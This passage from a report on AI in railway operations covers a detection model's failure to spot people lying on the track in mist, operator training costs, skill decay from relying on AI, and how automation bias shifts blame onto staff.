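| Standing | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Lying | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

The combination of mist and posture seems to explain the failure, but neither does alone. The team also considers whether video compression might have blurred the figure. The model still misses people in uncompressed test images, so compression is not needed to explain the result.

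From day 4 to day 8, the team checks whether the trains can run again in clear air. By the 3/n rule, 50 images without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 6%. To show a rate below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent images of people lying on the track, and ten photographs of the same dummy do not count as ten independent images. The team finds no misses in its test images.

On day 9, the team recommends that the trains run without drivers only in clear air, and that the supplier collect more training images of people lying in mist. The railway asks its assessor and the authority whether the new limits are acceptable. Instructors add two contrasting examples to the operators' course, one of a person lying on the track in clear air and one of a person lying on the track in mist.

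### Cost, skill decay and blame

Training mainly takes staff time. If 200 operators take a seven-hour course and four 90-minute refresher sessions in the first year, the total is 2,600 hours, or about 1.6 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. This excludes the instructors, the simulator and the shifts colleagues must cover. Each new model version with different failure patterns would require further training, which is a good reason to update the model less often.

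Using a model may also weaken the skills that people need to check it, as EPSF has warned. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people gave up more readily and performed worse on their own after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, although it cautions against applying the result to all tasks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items better with an AI's help but did not learn to do so alone. They became worse at spotting fake items unaided, though not at recognising real ones.

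A maintenance specialist who relies on a model could keep passing sound rails correctly while getting worse at finding cracks. Tests of specialists' skill need to include enough defective rails to reveal this decline, and staff should also do some of their real work without the model. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which some chess players improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with it. A specialist who records a judgement before comparing it with the model's will probably learn more than one who only reads the output.

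A more serious objection is that training can shift the blame for a bad model onto staff. Once operators have signed a form confirming that they can judge the outputs, the company or supplier may blame them for every error they accept. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. The laboratory figures support this wider view, since individual carelessness would explain very little when about three-quarters of Bahner's students followed the same wrong diagnosis.

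After an accident in which an operator accepted a wrong output, a railway company can test whether others would have done the same by replaying the event in the simulator to other trained operators, without telling them what happened. If 15 out of 20 also accept the output, the company should change the display, the procedure or the model, because replacing or retraining one person will not stop the next operator from making the same mistake. If only one in 20 accepts it, the company should look more closely at the original operator's training, though fatigue and workload on the day might also explain the difference.
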